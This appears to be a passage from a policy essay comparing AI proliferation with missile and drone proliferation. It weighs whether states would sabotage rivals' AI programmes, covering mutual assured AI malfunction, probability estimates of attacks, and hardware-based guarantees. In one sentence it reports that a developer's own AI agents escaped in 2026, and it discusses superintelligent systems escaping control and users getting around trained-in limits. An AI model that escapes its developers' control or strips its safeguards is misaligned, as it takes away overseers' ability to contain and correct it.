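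How much Iran gained from this is disputed. The July claim by Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, that Tehran was "dictating the terms of the peace" now looks too strong. By late November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, continuing strikes and an American naval blockade, although Iran still claimed control of the strait. Iran had also lost much of its industry. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, counts strikes on about 80 missile and drone sites. Iran may be able to assemble hundreds or even thousands of weapons from finished parts, but it has to rebuild factories and supply chains before it can make new parts or better designs.

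In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the raid destroyed about ten aircraft. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not prevent the attack, and Russia did not use it in response. Weaker states can now do serious damage at long range, but so far this ability has helped them fight wars more than prevent them.

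### Where AI models resemble missiles

AI spreads in some of the same ways as missiles. North Korea became a supplier by copying a Soviet missile, and Moonshot now gives everyone a model that matches an American one. Export controls on missiles and chips both work best when every important supplier takes part. The Shahed's history suggests that a follower may also produce something cheap that the leader wants to copy.

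Outsiders can watch a missile programme much more easily than an AI programme. A developer has to fly a long-range missile to know that it works, and satellites and radars can detect the launch and estimate the range. Japan learned a good deal about North Korea's programme in August 1998, when a rocket flew over its territory. An AI company can test a model inside a data centre without anyone noticing, and in Debs and Monteiro's analysis, hidden programmes of this kind lead to mistaken wars.

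Missiles are also expensive to duplicate. Iran's stock shrinks with each missile it fires, and Iran makes fewer engines when Israel bombs an engine plant. An AI model costs almost nothing to copy, and using it does not use it up. Only the chips that run it are scarce in the way missiles are, so an agreement like the MTCR could limit chips and the machines that make them but could do little about a model whose weights are already public.

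Civilian use may be the greatest obstacle to such an agreement. Missile technology has one important civilian use, launching satellites, and even that made missiles harder to control. The two missiles that Iran fired towards Diego Garcia, a British and American base 3,800 km away, were probably modified satellite launchers. But few countries need their own space rockets, so most lose little by giving them up.

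Drones have many more civilian uses than missiles, and governments have found it harder to keep strict rules on them. Washington has proposed looser MTCR rules for drones since 2017. Supporters argue that foreign competitors are taking business from American manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In October 2026 China tightened controls on some riskier drone equipment but eased exports of products now in wide civilian use, as Chen (2026) reported in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*. AI models have far more civilian users than drones do. If governments presumed against exporting any capable model, they would cut off foreign hospitals, banks and software companies along with foreign armies, and their own AI companies would lose many customers.

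## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

Export rules can do little about a model whose weights are already public, so a government that fears a rival's next model might try to stop the rival from building it. It could break into the rival's computers, cut the power to its data centres or bomb them. Its choice would depend on what an attack could achieve and what its leaders believed about AI.

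### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower all the others, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs (a comparison quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Since either outcome could destroy them, the rivals would act before the project was finished, by secretly spoiling its training runs or physically damaging its data centres. A government that expected this would see little point in racing for dominance.

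Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive. Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, objects that MAIM reverses the original logic. Mutual assured destruction discouraged war because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM works only if each side can successfully strike first. Both sides would therefore watch each other's projects anxiously for signs that it was time to strike.

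In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims. Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker, and estimates how likely each claim is to be true if the earlier ones are.

| Claim | Estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Chinese nuclear weapons might still deter the United States |
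| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may move its projects underground or think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that deterrence by sabotage works as described. The same estimates imply a 42 percent chance of damaging attacks, including a 17 percent chance of attacks after which the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who finds them reasonable should worry that attacks might not make the United States back down, as well as hope that deterrence works.

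Delaney's list of possible attacks starts with cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It then escalates to assassinating researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear explosions high above the country to destroy its electronics. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. But the mildest attacks may not cause a six-month delay. OpenAI lost only weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs and the pauses after its own agents escaped, so an attacker would probably have to disrupt several companies repeatedly.

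A state would also have to decide when to attack. AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test, and a company can add computing power a little at a time without giving its rivals an obvious reason to act. Mazarr thinks this makes the threat both hard to believe and dangerous, since a government might start a war over an ambiguous report. Delaney replies that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more if it were sure that NATO would never shoot. Small attacks could also show where the limits are before anyone fires a missile. This may work between two governments that understand each other well, but a training run can fail for many reasons, so the victim may not realize that the failure was a warning.

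### Which beliefs make an attack likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are much less worried. They analysed three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a preventive attack, if it came, would more probably aim to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They therefore worry most about an attack by the leader, whereas Delaney writes mainly about the follower.

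Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the version RAND published. The first is the expected shift in power. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first state to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

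The second variable is how well an attack would work, which depends partly on the target. A project that relies on a few enormous data centres is easier to stop than one with many protected sites. The third is the harm the attacker could suffer, which for nuclear powers includes the risk of a general war. The fourth is how inevitable conflict seems. A government that expects its rival to make intolerable demands once it is stronger has more reason to fight now than one that expects an unpleasant but bearable peace.

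Burdette and Demelash think leaders might "roll the iron dice" and go to war if they expected a permanent shift that left them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and also thought that force could prevent the shift without causing a general war. Few governments are likely to believe all of this at once, which is a good reason to consider war unlikely. But the beliefs are not independent, because a government convinced that superintelligence will decide everything may also talk itself into thinking that a limited strike will stay limited.

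Karl Mueller, another RAND political scientist, stresses in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it can do. In 1941, Japan's leaders began a disastrous war with the United States out of strategic desperation. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively.

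Leaders may also know too little to judge what a rival is doing. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants read intelligence reports that China had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Participants stressed that the US government needed to understand frontier AI in both countries and have a framework for working with private developers. A better understanding of frontier AI might keep a government from acting on a company's exaggerated claim, though it would not settle what AGI can do.

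Warning leaders about how powerful AI may become can be dangerous. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because keeping governments ignorant would also be reckless. Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that the US government could stop companies from overselling AGI, since that is how they attract investment.

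*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the case for racing to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, rivals have a strong reason to stop the race by force, which undermines the case for racing. An American official who wants to race for a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why China would let the United States win.

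### What fast copying changes

Copying weakens the first of Delaney's claims. The danger to China comes from the size of the American lead, and a week's lead in reaching superintelligence would not automatically make the United States supreme. If Chinese models stay nearly as good, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. Copying also weakens the second claim, because a government that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. If fast copying cut the first estimate from 70 to 40 percent and the second from 60 to 40, the chance of damaging attacks would fall from 42 to 16 percent. Delaney cautions that China has fewer chips and might not be able to compete even with the same models.

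Followers close behind the leader also make an attack less useful. Destroying the best project sets the frontier back only to the second-best, so if the second-best is two months behind, the attacker gains two months. To gain the six months in Delaney's definition, the attacker would have to stop every developer within six months of the frontier. With five such developers and an 80 percent chance of stopping each one, it would stop all five only about a third of the time.

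Mazarr makes a similar objection about physical targets, arguing that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Delaney answers that computing power is currently very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. Both can be right, because ruining one company's training run takes much less than crippling a national industry. But when several developers are nearly level, an attacker that wants a lasting delay has to try to cripple the whole industry.

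A follower may also prefer stealing a rival's technology to attacking its programme. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to make better use of the technology. China would then prioritise espionage, since sabotage would stop the work it hoped to copy.

The simple model of copying from the section on lags allows a rough comparison of sabotage and theft. Suppose the follower is four months behind, its own research moves at half the leader's pace, and copying closes an eighth of the remaining gap each month. If sabotage halts the leader for three months, the gap shrinks to about a month and a half. If spies steal the leader's best model and the methods behind it, the gap disappears at once. Nine months after the start of either operation, the gap would be back to almost three months. Theft therefore helps the follower at least as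 much as sabotage, and a government is less likely to go to war over it than over an attack on a data centre.

Theft does not slow the leader down, however, and some fears can be eased only by delay. A Chinese government that thought an American company was about to lose control of a superintelligent system would gain nothing by building its own copy. Fast copying makes this danger worse, because more organizations would have systems that might escape. The objection that followers will catch up therefore does not refute the argument about loss of control in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But attacking a rival's project is a poor remedy for this danger, because the attacker would have to stop every dangerous project, including any in its own country.

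If rivals can copy a new system within two months, the leading state rarely has a monopoly to protect, and so lacks the motive that Burdette and Demelash think most likely to cause an attack. But a leader that did gain a valuable monopoly would have to use it quickly. Suppose its new system could design a reliable missile defence that would take a year to build. With a two-month lead, the leader would have to delay every serious follower by another ten months to keep its monopoly until the defence was built. It might try covert sabotage first, since that is fast and deniable. This plan makes sense only if the leader thinks the new system is different from all the earlier ones that rivals soon matched.

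Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. Open weights reduce that motive by giving Russia strong models anyway, but they also give Russia and many other states better tools for cyberattacks. If five governments run the same copied hacking model, an American company that discovers sabotage will struggle to tell from the skill of the attack who was responsible, and might blame China for something Russia did.

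### Defence, threats and reassurance

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack, each with drawbacks. A state can protect its AI industry by hiding, hardening and duplicating the important parts. It has to pay for this before any attack happens, and a single neglected weakness may be enough for an attacker to succeed. Even good protection may not deter cyberattacks, because an attempt that costs almost nothing can be worth making even with a small chance of success.

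A state can also threaten to retaliate. This should deter a large missile strike on American data centres, which nobody could launch anonymously. It deters subtle sabotage less well, because the attacker may hope to escape blame and may doubt that the victim would risk a war over a failed training run. Threatening to retaliate in kind is also weaker against a state that is losing the race, which might gladly see both sides' AI projects damaged because the leader would lose more.

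The third way is to make peace more attractive, for example through joint research, shared technology or openness about what AI projects are for. Mueller thinks this will be easier with other countries than between the United States and China. It can conflict with protection, since a state cannot both make its data centres invulnerable and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also make the rival better at attacking. Being able to trace cyberattacks avoids most of these conflicts because it helps to deter an attacker without threatening anyone else.

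Mazarr proposes combining protection with reassurance, an approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither side could gain complete dominance at any single moment. On this view, a series of serious incidents, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, is more likely than a sudden loss of national power.

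The proposal suits a world of fast copying, in which neither side expects to fall far behind for long. It depends on progress staying gradual, and Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change leaders' minds. He found little sign that officials in either country expected one. But by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was publicly warning that AI might soon take over its own improvement, the sort of threshold that would worry a rival. If Chinese leaders came to expect this too, promises not to attack would matter most and be hardest to keep.

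Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely less on forecasts. They want the United States to be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to quickly counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a plan neither to win the race nor to slow it. Resilience is attractive when rivals copy quickly, because a country that can withstand a few months of inferiority has less reason to panic when someone else is ahead. But the ability to counter a rival's weapons may look threatening if it includes the ability to disable them first.

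People who favour deterrence by sabotage would give nearly opposite advice about security. The measures Delaney lists include building data centres in remote places, so that attacks kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what companies are doing and disrupt it without missiles. Weak security would also make theft easier and so speed up copying. Strong security would protect the leader's models from theft but close off espionage, which might leave a frightened follower with sabotage as its main option. Governments could reduce this problem by letting rivals verify a few important facts, such as the amount of computing power in use, without showing them the models. Delaney recommends research on verification whichever strategy a government prefers.

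### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Washington would struggle to convince a rival that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest explain why the usual ways of making such a promise credible may fail.

Governments often back a promise by ensuring that they would lose something if they broke it. A president might publicly declare that the United States will respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But a future gain in power weakens this guarantee, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer care what other states think, and its voters might not punish it for betraying an enemy. A financial guarantee weakens in the same way. If the United States deposited $600 billion that it would lose by attacking, the deposit would equal 2 percent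 of a $30 trillion economy. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be only 0.2 percent of it.

Spending money merely to show good faith would prove even less. A peaceful government might pay a large sum to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would pay at least as much, because it would also gain the chance to dominate everyone later, so rivals could not tell the two apart. Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which governments change and even a sincere one may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

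These problems are most severe if the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a government would go to war if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of losing its sovereignty. If it were certain of the American advantage, Washington would have to persuade it that the chance of abuse was below 20 percent. But if it saw a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, the risk to its sovereignty would be only a quarter of the chance of abuse. Washington would then only have to persuade it that the chance of abuse was below 80 percent.

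A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. The next table shows how much difference this could make if the risk of abuse is the same each month and the rival again tolerates a total risk of 20 percent.

| Expected length of the American advantage | Highest monthly risk the rival would tolerate |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 10.6% |
| 1 year | 1.8% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

Fast copying therefore makes a modest promise more useful. It also makes changes of government less of a concern, because a rival that expects to catch up in two months does not have to guess who will be president in eight years. This reasoning fails if the United States could do irreversible harm within days, before the rival caught up.

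Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. A more speculative idea is to keep many American AI chips in another country. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise not to attack. Unlike money held for a fixed period, the chips could stay there indefinitely, so the United States could not wait for their return before attacking. It could try to recapture them, but it would have to attack both the host and the rival at the same time.

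### Guarantees built into hardware

A state could try to make itself unable to use a dangerous ability, rather than promise not to use it. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Developers might train models to refuse to help conquer other countries, for instance by writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. But users can often get around such training, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove it cheaply. A rival would also have to trust that the United States had no secret model without these limits.

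Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would build limits on AI into the hardware that runs it. A chip might, for example, block any model that lacked an agreed safeguard. Patell and Guest discuss using such mechanisms to deny otherwise capable systems the abilities most useful for attacking other states. Petrie and Aarne, who co-wrote the FlexHEG proposal, have also considered using them to preserve a balance of power when one country would otherwise pull far ahead.

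Limits built into chips would survive copying better than limits trained into a model, provided that the copy ran on a restricted chip. But a rival could run a stolen or published model on unrestricted chips. If only American chips were restricted, the United States would be holding itself back while others caught up. That might reassure China, but Washington would be hard to persuade. An agreement covering both countries would need inspections to find unrestricted chips and hidden data centres. The restrictions could also be too narrow. A model that cannot plan an invasion may still help engineers design better missiles, and blocking all such research would mean giving up many of AI's civilian benefits.

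FlexHEGs may also arrive too late. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that they could take several years to develop, and companies have already installed millions of chips without them. Governments that want to reassure one another sooner would have to start with cruder measures, such as declaring their largest data centres and letting inspectors check how much computing power these contain.
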